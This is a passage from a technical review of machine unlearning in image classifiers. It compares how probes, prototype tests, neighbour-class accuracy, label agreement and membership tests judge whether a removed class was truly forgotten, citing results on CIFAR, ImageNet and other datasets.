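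They also devised a measure that needs no new classifier. Dimensional alignment is the extent to which the forget images' features lie along the main directions of the retained images' features:

DA = ‖F_f F_fᵀ U Uᵀ‖ / ‖F_f F_fᵀ‖

F_f holds the features of the forget images, U holds the main directions of the retained features, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the retained features have one main direction, (1, 0), and every forget image has the features (0.6, 0.8), the alignment is 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the alignment was 0.34 for the original model and 0.79 for the retrained one. Training on a class produces directions specific to that class, whereas a model that has never seen the class represents its images with features learnt from other classes. The difference was smaller on datasets with more classes, with 0.50 for the original model and 0.74 for the retrained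 one on CIFAR-100, and 0.59 and 0.73 on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Removing classes from ImageNet

In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) examined features on a much larger scale. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and removed 100 classes at once. They then used the features for other tasks, such as recognising everyday objects or the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011. A simple classifier assigned each test image a class by a vote among the five labelled images with the most similar features.

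One of the methods, pseudo-labelling, trains the model to give each forget image the retained label that the original model found most likely. After unlearning 100 random classes, the model had a forget accuracy of 1.0% and a retain accuracy of 76.9% on test images, slightly better than the retrained model's retain accuracy of 75.6%. But its features were still almost as useful as the original model's for classifying the bird images, with an accuracy of 43.3% compared with 43.4%. The retrained model's features had an accuracy of 36.9%.

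They also compared features with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. All nine methods left the model closer to the original than to the retrained model. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the retrained ResNet-50 started from new random weights, whereas every unlearned model started as a copy of the original. Even two networks trained separately on identical data would differ somewhat. Measuring how much of the distance is due to the removed classes would require a second model trained on all 1,000 classes. The bird results are less open to this objection, because accuracy on a new task depends less on the starting weights.

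Choosing forget classes at random can make a method look better than it is. If a model forgets one breed of dog but keeps dozens of others, the retrained model still learns dog features, so its features resemble the original model's whether or not a method has done anything. Kim, Cha and Kim therefore also chose forget classes by similarity. They averaged the features of each class and removed the ImageNet classes with the highest cosine similarity to the classes of the later task. This made the original and retrained models differ more than random removal did. As the number of removed classes rose from 100 to 300, the accuracy-based score for pseudo-labelling hardly changed, while the feature-based score fell. Because a model can still learn similar features from related classes in the training data, removing one CIFAR-100 class but keeping its four relatives is a mild test of whether a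 method changes the features.

### Requests that match no class

Choi and Na, who built MUFAC and MUCAC, object to the task itself because real removal requests often don't match a class. A model that estimates age has no output that corresponds to the person who asks for removal. A logit mask or BiasShift therefore has no output to suppress, and success on CIFAR is not evidence that a method could handle the request.

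This objection is stronger for CIFAR than for face identification, where each person has an output. But a face system may also identify people by comparing the features of two photographs, without choosing from a fixed list of names. Editing the last layer would have no effect there, so a forget accuracy of zero would be irrelevant to the person who asked for removal.

### Retrained models can also separate the missing class

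The main reply to the evidence from probes is that a probe can pick out a class from a model's features even if the model never learnt that class. Muizz and colleagues trained a probe on each model's features to separate the forget class from all the others. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen forget image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen retained image. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

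The retrained models scored 0.977 on CIFAR-10, 0.972 on CIFAR-20 and 0.956 on CIFAR-100. The original models scored 0.992, 0.991 and 0.981, and the models edited by SSD, LFSSD and UnAct were close to the originals. The retrained models were trained without the forget class, so its separability cannot come from its own images. The probe used features that the models had learnt from the retained classes. For example, a network that has learnt to tell boys, men and women apart has learnt most of the features needed to pick out girls.

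A high probe score after unlearning is therefore not proof that a method failed. What matters is how far the score exceeds the retrained model's, and by this measure the excess is small but not zero. On CIFAR-100, the chance of ranking a pair of images wrongly was 4.4% for the retrained models and 1.9% for the originals.

AUROC makes the retrained models look much closer to the originals than the probe of Seo and colleagues does, because the two tests ask for different things. Suppose the forget class is "girl" and a probe ranks girls above every image from the 95 classes outside "people". Suppose also that it can't tell girls from babies, boys, men or women at all, so it ranks a girl above one of those images half the time. The AUROC is then

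(95 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 99 = 0.98

A probe that must choose one label out of 100 has a harder task, because "girl" has to score higher than every other label on the same image. If it guesses among the five kinds of people, it gets only 20% of the girls right. AUROC averages over all retained images, most of which look nothing like a girl, whereas accuracy depends mostly on the most similar classes. Equally good features can therefore produce an AUROC of 0.956 and an accuracy of 50.8%.

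This doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues got 85.2% for a retrained CIFAR-100 model, since their probe also had to choose among all the labels. The original models in the two papers had the same probe accuracy, 75.0%, but retraining lowered it by 24 points in one paper and raised it by 10 in the other. Sampling noise is only a few points, so it can't explain the difference. The choice of forget class or the way each group trained its probe might. A probe trained on features that were never fitted to the forget class may also give that label to too many images, which raises its accuracy on that class and lowers it on the others.

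Gao and colleagues' ten-class results fit the idea that similar retained classes supply the missing features. When two superclasses were absent from training, the retrained model's probe accuracy on them was 60.94%, well below the original model's 75.90%. Accuracy after random relabelling was 72.08%, 11 points higher than after retraining, whereas with a single class removed it was no higher than after retraining. The two experiments also differ in which classes are removed and how much training data remains, so the comparison is not clean. Still, it suggests that removing a group of similar classes together tests the features better than removing one.

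### Why prototype tests are unstable on CIFAR-100

Habbati and colleagues used a second way to recover a class, which needs only five of its images. They averaged the five images' features into a prototype and counted how many other forget images they could identify with it. They removed each of ten classes in turn and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The next table compares their results with those of the probes above. SalUn here is the version that Habbati and colleagues ran. All figures are percentages except AUROC.

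| Test and unlearning method | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, unlearned | CIFAR-100, retrained | CIFAR-100, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, last layer tuned (Seo and colleagues) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 50.8 | 74.2 |
| Probe accuracy, random relabelling (Gao and colleagues) | 77.35 | 92.49 | 85.20 | 79.00 |
| Probe recall, SalUn (Habbati and colleagues) | 91.8 | 98.0 | 87.4 | 92.5 |
| Prototype recovery, SalUn (Habbati and colleagues) | 41.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
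| Probe AUROC, logit mask (Muizz and colleagues) | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.981 |

On CIFAR-10, all five tests show that the unlearned features hold more information about the forget class than the retrained features do. The prototype test gives the largest difference, about 52 points. On CIFAR-100, some tests show an excess and others do not.

The prototype test has little power on CIFAR-100. An untrained network, which responds only to features such as colour and texture, recovered 22.4% of the images there, so the retrained model's 25.5% is barely higher than the score without any training. Results also varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes to compare the methods reliably, four times as many as they used. SalUn's apparent match with retraining is therefore weak evidence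 that it removed anything.

The score also depends on which layers a method changes. On CIFAR-100, the prototype test recovered 59.0% of the forget images when the late layers were frozen and 25.5% after SalUn, although the linear probe recovered nearly the same number in both cases. Changing the late layers can scatter a class enough that a prototype built from five images fails to recover it, while a probe trained on more data still recovers it easily.

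### When changing the outputs is enough

Whether it matters that these tests are easy to pass depends on why the owner wants to remove the class. Gao and colleagues mention removing classes from a classifier as a use of unlearning outside privacy. For example, a shop that no longer sells lamps may only want its software to stop answering "lamp". Forget accuracy and retain accuracy measure what that owner cares about, and the logit mask works very well. The owner could also delete the output, which would leave no unusual bias for anyone to find. A slower method would be worth using only if it had some other advantage.

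Privacy requests are harder to satisfy this way. Muizz and colleagues found that a few training steps on a handful of forget images restored much of the class after both UnAct and SSD. Anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it or read its features, which someone who sees only its labels can't do.

Such a person would need labelled images of the forgotten class to train a probe, and could use the same images to train one on the retrained model. On CIFAR-10 the unlearned model would give them an advantage of 15 to 27 points, based on the two studies that measured probe accuracy after random relabelling or last-layer tuning. On CIFAR-100 the advantage might be 23 points or zero, depending on which study is the better guide.

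## Which retained classes lose accuracy

If similarity between classes makes unlearning hard, the classes most similar to the forget class should lose the most accuracy. These losses would barely change mean retain accuracy. Suppose the four classes that share a CIFAR-100 superclass with the forget class each lose 20 points and the other 95 lose nothing. The mean over the 99 retained classes then falls by 4 × 20 / 99, or about 0.81 points. In Pins, removing one person leaves 104 others. If one lookalike loses 50 points and the rest lose nothing, the mean falls by 50/104, or about 0.48 points.

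With SSD's better settings, Muizz and colleagues got a gap of 0.51 points for "baby". This could likewise be about half a point on every retained class, or 12.6 points on each of boy, girl, man and woman and none on the others. Only separate results for those four classes could show which.

### Adjacent and remote classes

In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report accuracy separately for retained images closely related to the forget images (the adjacent part) and for all other retained images (the remote part). In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to predict CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, then removed the subclass "aquarium fish" from the superclass "fish". The adjacent part is the other four kinds of fish (flatfish, ray, shark and trout), and the remote part is the other 95 subclasses.

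Their two-stage method is meant to reduce accuracy on the forget images as much as possible, not to match a retrained model, which would still label some aquarium fish as fish.

The first stage raises the loss on the forget images, L_f, while holding the loss on the remote images, L_rem, at its original value, L₀. It minimises

−L_f + k × (L_rem − L₀) + (μ/2) × (L_rem − L₀)²

μ is fixed at 10, and k starts at 0. After every step, k increases by μ × (L_rem − L₀). For example, if the remote loss rises from 0.10 to 0.15, k goes from 0 to 0.5, and the next step puts more weight on bringing the loss back down. If the remote loss drops below 0.10, k shrinks again. With this technique, called an augmented Lagrangian, the researchers don't have to choose a fixed balance between forgetting and retention.

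The first stage does nothing to protect accuracy on the adjacent images. By the end of that stage, the model correctly labelled none of the adjacent test images but still 84.73% of the remote ones.

The second stage trains on the adjacent images to recover accuracy on them. Ordinary training would also restore the model's ability to recognize aquarium fish, so the method first removes from each update any component that would change L_f or L_rem. Suppose the gradient for the adjacent images is (2, 1, 3), while the gradients for the forget and remote images point along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The update then uses only (0, 0, 3), which to a first approximation leaves L_f and L_rem unchanged.

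This protects only the average loss on the forget images. Two forget images with losses of 5 and 5 have the same average as two with losses of 0.1 and 9.9, but in the second case the model recognises one of them. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen: forget accuracy climbed while the average loss stayed level. They therefore also penalise changes in the distribution of losses, using the squared Wasserstein-2 distance:

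W₂² = (1/N) × Σ (a_i − b_i)²

The a_i are the losses on the N forget images after the first stage and the b_i are the current losses, both sorted from smallest to largest. In the example, W₂² is 4.9², or about 24. With 20 possible labels, an image the model labels correctly has a loss of at most log 20, or about 3. Recovering an image whose loss was 10 therefore adds at least 49 to the sum, which limits how many images the model can recover.

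The table gives test accuracies in per cent for some of the methods Cheng and colleagues compared. The last column is calculated from the two before it. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its error on the forget images, and GDR adjusts the updates for forgetting and retention when they conflict.

| Model | Aquarium fish | Adjacent (4 subclasses) | Remote (95 subclasses) | All 99 retained |
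|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.00 | 80.00 | 85.33 | 85.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.33 | 77.83 | 83.89 | 83.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.00 | 59.00 | 80.57 | 79.70 |
| SSD | 33.00 | 39.25 | 67.23 | 66.10 |
| GDR | 8.67 | 22.33 | 79.93 | 77.60 |
| SCRUB | 7.00 | 54.75 | 75.42 | 74.58 |
| SalUn | 3.00 | 34.90 | 71.78 | 70.29 |
| DELETE | 0.67 | 2.83 | 82.09 | 78.89 |
| Two-stage method | 2.33 | 78.17 | 81.10 | 80.98 |

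Five of these methods reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to below 10%. Among those five, DELETE has the second-highest mean retain accuracy, more than four points above SCRUB's. But after DELETE, the model correctly classifies fewer than 3% of images from the other four fish subclasses, compared with 54.75% after SCRUB. DELETE lowered mean retain accuracy by 6.2 points, and half of that loss comes from these four of the 99 retained subclasses.

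The missing data do not explain the damage to the other fish, because a model that Cheng and colleagues retrained without aquarium fish scored 83.92% on the adjacent subclasses and 83.37% on the remote ones. SSD's result may be partly due to its settings. Cheng and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1, which also did a lot of damage in some of Muizz and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments. SSD also lost 18 points on the remote subclasses, which poor settings would explain better than similarity.

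The second stage adds less than the table suggests. Cheng and colleagues also ran the first stage alone, with the constraint covering all the retained images, including the adjacent ones. Accuracy was 5.00% on aquarium fish, 72.75% on the adjacent subclasses and 84.08% on the remote ones. (These figures follow the paper's text, because the row labels in the published table for this test appear to be swapped.) The full method scores about five points higher than this simpler version on the four adjacent subclasses and three points lower on the 95 remote ones. Much of its advantage over the other methods must therefore come from holding the retained loss steady while forgetting.

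The penalty on the loss distribution also lowered accuracy on the adjacent classes, from 87.00% to 78.17%. Without the penalty, the model still classified 14.33% of the aquarium fish images correctly, so forgetting the target class conflicted here with protecting similar classes, even though the method is designed to do both.

The size of the damage varies with the dataset and the network. When Cheng and colleagues used a Vision Transformer and removed "dog" from the mammals of Tiny-ImageNet, DELETE scored 37.33% on the other mammals and 89.64% on the remote classes. On CelebA, they sorted faces into four classes by sex and smile, and removed the women in one class who were neither young nor wearing glasses. DELETE then misclassified all the other women in that class, while its accuracy on the other three classes rose from 90.82% to 93.97%. But in some networks, neighbours can survive without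 special protection. With a Vision Transformer on the original fish task, SCRUB scored 89.58% on the adjacent subclasses and recognised only 3% of the aquarium fish, about as good as the two-stage method.

Cheng and colleagues also tried making the split without superclasses. They found each forget image's 20 nearest retained images in feature space, counted how often each retained image appeared in these lists, and treated the top 10% as adjacent. They report similar performance with this split. The method also tolerated mistakes in the superclass split. When they moved a random 20% of the adjacent images to the remote part, adjacent accuracy fell by less than a point.

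### When the neighbours have their own labels

Subclass removal is an especially hard test for neighbours because they share a label with the forget images. The simplest way for a model to stop labelling aquarium fish "fish" is to stop using that label, which leaves no correct label for trout. DELETE does something close to this by training the model to give "fish" zero probability on every forget image. When a whole class is removed, its neighbours keep their own labels, and their accuracy can even rise because there is one fewer competing label.

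Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, tested the unlearning of whole classes on CIFAR-10. They averaged the original model's features for the forget class, ranked the 9,000 retained test images by closeness to that average, and calculated accuracy on the nearest 2%, 5% and 10%. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18, in per cent. NegGrad is their name for gradient ascent.

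| Model | All retained test images | Nearest 10% | Nearest 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 77.56 | 57.78 |
| Retrained | 94.71 | 84.11 | 81.11 |
| NegGrad | 81.37 | 54.89 | 37.78 |
| SalUn | 89.09 | 73.22 | 63.89 |
| Random relabelling | 91.41 | 71.33 | 61.67 |
| DELETE | 94.03 | 78.78 | 74.44 |

Retraining raised accuracy on the nearest 2% of images by 23 points. The original model presumably gave many of these images the forget label, which the retrained model cannot do. Nearly all of the retrained model's gain in overall accuracy comes from the nearest 10%.

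This makes the original model a misleading baseline. On the nearest 2% of retained images, SalUn was six points more accurate than the original model but 17 points less accurate than the retrained model. On all retained images, it was less than six points below the retrained model. DELETE was 6.7 points below the retrained model on the nearest 2% and 0.7 points below it overall. The nearest 2% is only 180 images, so a difference of a few points could be noise, but SalUn's 17-point shortfall is too large to be noise.

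Accuracy therefore drops most near the forget class even when the neighbours have their own labels, but the drop can be much smaller. DELETE classified 74.44% of the nearest images correctly in this experiment, compared with 2.83% of the other fish in the subclass experiment. The two experiments also differ in their datasets, training and definitions of a neighbour, so the change of task may not explain the whole difference.

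Ha and colleagues also propose a measure of damage that needs no retained images. They alter each forget image slightly, in the direction that most increases the original model's error, to get an image near the boundary with another class. They take the original model's class probabilities for the altered image, set the forget class to zero, rescale the rest, and compare the result with the unlearned model's probabilities. The over-unlearning score is the average divergence between the two, and lower is better.

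This score is a poor substitute for testing the neighbours. A logit mask would get a perfect 0 by definition. The retrained model got 0.238, worse than seven of the nine existing methods, though Ha and colleagues may not see this as a flaw, since they do not treat retraining as the ideal. Two methods with similar scores (0.144 and 0.158) differed by 21 points in accuracy on the nearest 2% of images.

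Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They removed the digit 9 with two separate methods, gradient ascent and training on random labels, both using only the forget images. The closer another digit's features were to those of 9, the more accuracy it lost relative to retraining.

They also derive this pattern for a linear model that forgets one data point through gradient ascent. The extra squared error on a retained point, compared with retraining, grows roughly with the square of the dot product between the two points. For points of equal length, a retained point with a cosine of 0.8 to the forgotten one has 16 times as much extra error as a point with a cosine of 0.2.

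A second result, for random labels, applies to linear classifiers with more features than training points. After fine-tuning on all the retained data, the model again matches a retrained model on those data points, but the two can still differ on new points that resemble the forgotten ones. If this carries over to neural networks, accuracy on training images of the neighbouring classes could recover fully while accuracy on test images of the same classes remains reduced.

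### How far forgetting spreads

Ahmed and colleagues treat the spread of forgetting as something to control, not just a fault. Their model assigns a number, called an energy, to each pair of an image and a label, and predicts the label with the lowest energy. To forget tigers, the method raises the energy of "tiger" on tiger images, with a penalty that stops the energies from growing without limit. Another term applies a weaker version of the same increase to retained images that resemble the forget images.

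The strength of that push depends on the image's DINOv2 features. Let v be a retained image's features after subtracting the average over all the images, and let S hold the five main directions in which the forget images vary. The weight is

‖S v‖² / ‖v‖²

An image's weight is the fraction of its feature vector's squared length that lies along the main directions. For example, if the only main direction is (1, 0), an image with feature vector v = (3, 4) has a weight of 9/25, or 0.36.

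They tested this on 26 classes from DomainNet, which shows the same objects in photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings. In each test, they removed only the sketches of one class. The last column of the table shows the fall in average accuracy over the retained classes, calculated from their results.

| Forget class | Nearest class (similarity) | Accuracy lost by nearest class | Average loss, in points |
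|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Lion (0.55) | 75% | 19.3 |
| Scissors | Pliers (0.78) | 46% | 18.9 |
| Lion | Tiger (0.56) | 9% | 15.0 |

Forgetting tigers removed nearly all accuracy on lions, whereas forgetting lions had little effect on accuracy for tigers, although the similarity was almost the same in both directions. Ahmed and colleagues write that the nearest class is always the most affected, but in the third case it lost less accuracy than the average class. Similarity to the forget class is therefore a useful sign that a class may lose accuracy, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a given class will lose.

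In the results for tigers, some of the accuracy loss extends beyond the nearest class. Retained classes with a similarity above 0.25 lost a median of 28%, compared with 11% for the rest. Across all 25 retained classes, the correlation between similarity and lost accuracy was 0.76, though Ahmed and colleagues say most of it comes from lions.

Forgetting also spreads without the extra term, presumably because the classes share most of the network. The correlation was still 0.63 with the term switched off. Keeping the term but freezing the shared layers lowered the correlation to 0.52 and gave an average retain accuracy of 92.1% instead of 77.9%. However, the model still recognised about 39% of the tiger sketches, compared with 4% when the last group of shared layers could change.

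Ahmed and colleagues want forgetting to spread somewhat to similar faces, to protect privacy. If a face model forgets one person but keeps very similar faces, someone might be able to reconstruct the removed face from the remaining features. They therefore suggest removing a person together with their closest lookalikes in some applications, and controlling how far the forgetting spreads.

The experiments included no faces and no reconstruction attack, so the benefit is still hypothetical. The harm is easier to predict. For example, someone who looks like the removed person might no longer be able to unlock a door with their face, even though they never asked to be removed. Retraining without the removed person would not normally cause this, so deliberately spreading the forgetting to similar classes is a different goal from making the model behave as if it had never seen that person.

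Ahmed and colleagues also removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn with the extra term off. The other nine classes kept an average of 98.5% of their accuracy. Removing "truck" lowered the mean accuracy of the other nine from 68.7% to 65.6%. If only "automobile" had lost accuracy, it would have lost 28 points, but they publish only the mean.

### Similar images when the class remains

Some tests of damage to similar retained images remove only part of a class, or scattered images from all classes. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) built a "retain-similar" set to measure this damage. They removed 5,000 random training images from CIFAR-10 and, for each one, found the most similar retained image of the same class, using the cosine similarity of the original model's features. Dropping duplicates left 4,575 images.

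Their method resets and retrains the weights that matter more to the forget images than to the retained ones. They compared it with a baseline that selects weights only by their importance to the forget images. On the retain-similar set, the baseline was 0.31 percentage points less accurate than the retrained model, and their method was 0.04 points less accurate. These gaps are about 14 and 2 images out of 4,575, so the difference is weak evidence for the new method.

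Both models were also closer to retraining on the similar images than on the full retain set, where the shortfalls were 0.49 and 0.11 points. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the similar images lie in crowded parts of feature space, where many other training images help the model recover them. The experiments with whole classes and subclasses found the opposite pattern, but the results are compatible because a model can easily still classify a cat similar to a forgotten one when thousands of other cats remain in the training data. The set contains only same-class pairs, so a version for class unlearning would have to look for the nearest image from any other class, preferably among the test images.

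Unlearning a large part of a class can lower accuracy on the images of that class that remain. Dolgova and Stich removed half of the "couch" images from CIFAR-100. They tested influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would change without the removed images and edits them accordingly. The resulting model's accuracy was 0.3 points below the retrained model's on all the retained training images, but 25.0 points below on the remaining couches. Couches were about 0.5% of the retained images, so the gap on couches lowered the average by about 0.13 points. When they removed 90% of the couches, the gaps were 2.1 points overall and 81.2 points on the remaining couches.

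Random relabelling did not seem to harm accuracy on couches in the test set. After half the class was removed, the relabelled model scored 0.6 points above the retrained model on test couches, even though it scored 4.2 points below it on the whole test set. But it still recognised 73.2% of the removed couches, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model. Incomplete forgetting can therefore offset damage within the same class, and a single accuracy figure for that class would miss both problems. This cannot happen to the forget class when a whole class is removed, because none of its images are meant to be kept.

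### What a per-class report should contain

A useful report would give the test accuracy of every retained class for the original, the unlearned and the retrained model. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues publish a table like this for their random removal, and three of its rows show why all three models matter:

| Class | Original | Unlearned | Retrained | Unlearned minus retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
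| Cat | 78.3 | 68.9 | 67.4 | +1.5 |
| Bird | 85.5 | 77.8 | 79.6 | −1.8 |
| Deer | 89.3 | 84.1 | 87.1 | −3.0 |

The unlearned model's largest drop from the original is on "cat", at 9.4 points, but the retrained model did even worse on cats, so the unlearning method did no extra harm there. The unlearned model falls furthest below the retrained model on "deer", where its drop from the original is smaller. The retrained model had only 35 passes over the data and the original had 50, which may explain part of the general drop in accuracy, so a fair comparison requires the same training recipe for both.

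Picking out the worst class after seeing the results can mislead, particularly on CIFAR-100. Suppose there are 15 images among a class's 100 test images that exactly one of two equally good models classifies correctly. The difference in the models' accuracies then has a standard deviation of about four points. Among 99 such classes, the largest loss would typically be around ten points by chance alone. Researchers should therefore name the classes similar to the forgotten one before unlearning, report their average and worst results, and repeat the experiment with several training seeds.

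Evaluators can choose the neighbouring classes by superclass, by feature similarity, or by which classes the original model confuses with the forgotten one. Dolgova and Stich offer another check that needs no retrained model. They apply one step of gradient ascent on the forget images to a copy of the original model, group the retained images by similarity to the forget set, and measure how much accuracy each group loses. Grouping the images by class instead would show which classes are most at risk from that kind of update, though not necessarily from a method that works differently.

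The report should also list the labels the model assigns to the images it misclassifies. If a model labels women "man" after forgetting "girl", it has probably lost features that distinguish people from one another, but if it labels them "lamp", the damage is wider. If it still labels many images of women "girl", it has not forgotten the class, however low its accuracy on photographs of girls.

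## What the retrained model does with images of the removed class

A classifier has to give every image a label from its list, even if the image belongs to a class it wasn't trained on. A model retrained without a class usually labels images of that class as a similar-looking retained class. An unlearned model that behaves like the retrained one should therefore make the same mistakes, but forget accuracy doesn't distinguish between wrong labels.

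### Where removed trucks go

Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, removed "truck" from CIFAR-10 and recorded which labels a ResNet-18 then gave the truck images. The table shows the percentage of truck images that received each label. No model labelled any of these images "truck".

| Model | Automobile | Aeroplane | Ship | The six animal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 69.32 | 13.47 | 12.60 | 4.61 |
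| Fine-tuning | 70.29 | 12.38 | 13.12 | 4.21 |
| CoUn | 69.60 | 13.96 | 13.13 | 3.31 |

The retrained model classified more than 95% of the truck images as one of the three other vehicle classes. Random guessing among the nine remaining labels, six of which are animals, would have put only a third of the images in those vehicle classes.

Khalil and colleagues' method, CoUn, continues training the model on only the retained images. It adds a contrastive loss to the usual one. The contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same photograph and pushes apart the features of different photographs, including some from the same class. This spreads out the features within each class, and the features of the forgotten images move towards those of similar retained images. The usual loss keeps the features of the retained images in place.

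Plain fine-tuning had almost the same effect. If the percentages cover all 5,000 training images of trucks, the share labelled "automobile" has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so the difference between the two methods is too small to favour CoUn. Neither method trains the model to give trucks a particular wrong label, which is probably why the model assigns them to the most similar classes in both cases.

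### Rockets and the sea

When researchers remove only a subclass, the model can still output the correct superclass label, and similar classes can make that label easy to predict. In separate experiments, Foster and colleagues removed the rocket images and the sea images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-20. The table gives the percentage of test images of the removed subclass that each model still assigned to the correct superclass, followed by the result of the usual membership inference attack.

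| Model | Rocket, accuracy | Rocket, attack | Sea, accuracy | Sea, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.34 | 89.40 | 96.27 | 90.80 |
| Retrained | 10.74 | 3.85 | 91.47 | 52.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.75 | 18.67 | 82.69 | 62.82 |
| UNSIR | 59.20 | 33.53 | 95.49 | 80.44 |
| Bad Teacher | 6.41 | 0.00 | 75.13 | 0.00 |
| Random relabelling | 0.76 | 6.60 | 46.78 | 4.45 |
| SSD | 2.17 | 10.80 | 75.35 | 21.80 |

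The retrained model's high accuracy on the sea comes from the similar outdoor scenes that stayed in the training data. To reach zero accuracy, a model would have to recognise the sea well enough to avoid the obvious label every time. Random relabelling has the lowest accuracy on the sea and is the furthest from the retrained model, at 45 points below it. SSD is 16 points below the retrained model.

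Forget accuracy is a weak test of whether a model has unlearned the sea class, because the original and retrained models differ by less than five points. On this measure, the original model is closer to the retrained one than any unlearning method except UNSIR. The membership attack separates the two models much more, with scores of 90.80% for the original and 52.09% for the retrained model. UNSIR scored 80.44% on the attack, which suggests that it matched the retrained model's forget accuracy mainly by changing the original model little. Fine-tuning came closest to the retrained model's attack score, but its retain accuracy was 72.50%, compared with 81.30% after retraining.

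The right target for rockets is much lower and less certain. The retrained model's accuracy is 10.74%, with a standard deviation of 3.40 points, so the results for fine-tuning and Bad Teacher are both compatible with it. UNSIR clearly removed too little. SSD and random relabelling probably removed too much, although they would have looked like the two best methods if the target were zero.

The Vision Transformer gave a different result for SSD but not for random relabelling. After being retrained without the sea class, it still classified 95.12% of the sea images correctly. Its accuracy on those images was 97.05% after unlearning with SSD, but only 21.42% with random relabelling and 25.97% with Bad Teacher.

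### The Streisand effect

Errors that no retrained model would make can reveal what the owner removed. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The standard example is a model that consistently classifies a Boeing as a mushroom.

The sea results show how an outsider might exploit this. Suppose someone suspects that the owner of a CIFAR-20 model removed sea photographs, and tests the model on their own pictures of seas, plains and clouds. A retrained model would do well on all three. If the model got most plains and clouds right but fewer than half of the seas, as might happen after random relabelling, the difference would be hard to explain as ordinary error.

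A very low membership score can be a warning sign for the same reason. The retrained model was confident enough on images of the sea for the attack to count 52.09% of them as training data, so Bad Teacher's score of 0.00 on the same images shouldn't be read as perfect privacy. Foster and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed 100 random images from CIFAR-10. Random relabelling lowered accuracy on those images to 59.04%, compared with 94.10% for the retrained model.

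The leak is somewhat different when the owner removes a whole class. If "truck" remains on the list of labels but the model never uses it, anyone can guess which class is missing, even if the owner retrained the model properly. Strange errors on trucks would also reveal that the model had once learnt the class. That could matter if the class is a person who does not want others to know that a company ever had their photographs.

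### Agreement on individual images

Two models can label the same share of trucks "automobile" without labeling the same trucks that way. If each gives that label to 70 out of 100 trucks, the two sets may have as few as 40 trucks in common. Muizz and colleagues therefore measured agreement, the percentage of forget-class test images that the unlearned and retrained models label the same way. The table compares agreement with Δ, the gap to retraining, averaged over five forget classes for a ResNet-18.

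| Method | CIFAR-10, Δ | CIFAR-10, agreement | CIFAR-100, Δ | CIFAR-100, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.29 | 65.5 | 0.51 | 39.6 |
| LFSSD | 0.11 | 62.5 | 0.38 | 43.2 |
| Logit mask | 0.09 | 62.4 | 0.33 | 45.0 |
| UnAct | 0.08 | 31.4 | 1.14 | 27.8 |

UnAct has the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 but agrees with the retrained model only half as often as the other methods do. Muizz and colleagues, who developed UnAct, consider this a weakness and attribute it to weakening channels without updating the network's stored normalisation statistics. The channels that respond most to a forgotten cat may also be the ones that make it resemble a dog, so weakening them could make the model less likely to label the image a dog.

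A logit mask gives each forgotten image the original model's second-choice label. On CIFAR-10, that label differs from the retrained model's for more than a third of the images. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because two models retrained with different seeds would also disagree on some images. Muizz and colleagues used only one seed and do not report how often two retrained models agree, so the highest agreement a method could reasonably reach is unknown.

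The truck results give a rough estimate of how often two models would agree by chance. If two models assigned labels to trucks in the same proportions as the retrained model, but independently of each other, they would agree on about 0.693² + 0.135² + 0.126², or 51%, of the trucks. Agreement of 62% to 65% would not be far above that. However, Muizz and colleagues removed other classes, whose images may spread differently over the remaining labels.

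### A membership test that uses the nearest class

The doctoral thesis of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, turns the retrained model's mistakes into a test. The usual membership attack asks whether single images were in the training data, whereas this one asks whether the model ever trained on the class. It works as follows:

1. Retrain several models without the forget class, for example "automobile".
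2. For each retained class, such as "truck", take the score that a retrained model gives that label on test images. Train a simple classifier on this one number to separate trucks from the other retained images.
3. Apply the classifier to test images of automobiles, and record the percentage that it accepts as trucks. The retained class with the highest average percentage over the retrained models is the nearest class.
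4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the nearest class with the unlearned model's scores, and compare the two percentages.

If a truck score above 5 separates trucks from other images, the test measures what share of automobiles also score above 5. In the retrained models, about 90% of automobiles did. A model in which only 5% do was almost certainly modified by some method other than retraining.

The table gives some of the thesis's results for a ResNet-18. Scores for the usual attack are averaged over all CIFAR-10 classes and run in the opposite direction from those above, so the original model scores 0.02 and the retrained one scores 100. SCAR moves the features of forget images towards other classes. SVD is the method from *Deep Unlearning*. The last column gives the accuracy of U-LiRA, a stronger attack that learns from several unlearned and retrained models to tell which kind of model produced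 a prediction. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Usual attack | Automobiles accepted as trucks | Beavers accepted as shrews (CIFAR-100) | U-LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100 | 89.6 | 75.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 96.53 | 75.7 | 54.0 | 72.57 |
| SCAR | 95.87 | 51.9 | 43.1 | 92.38 |
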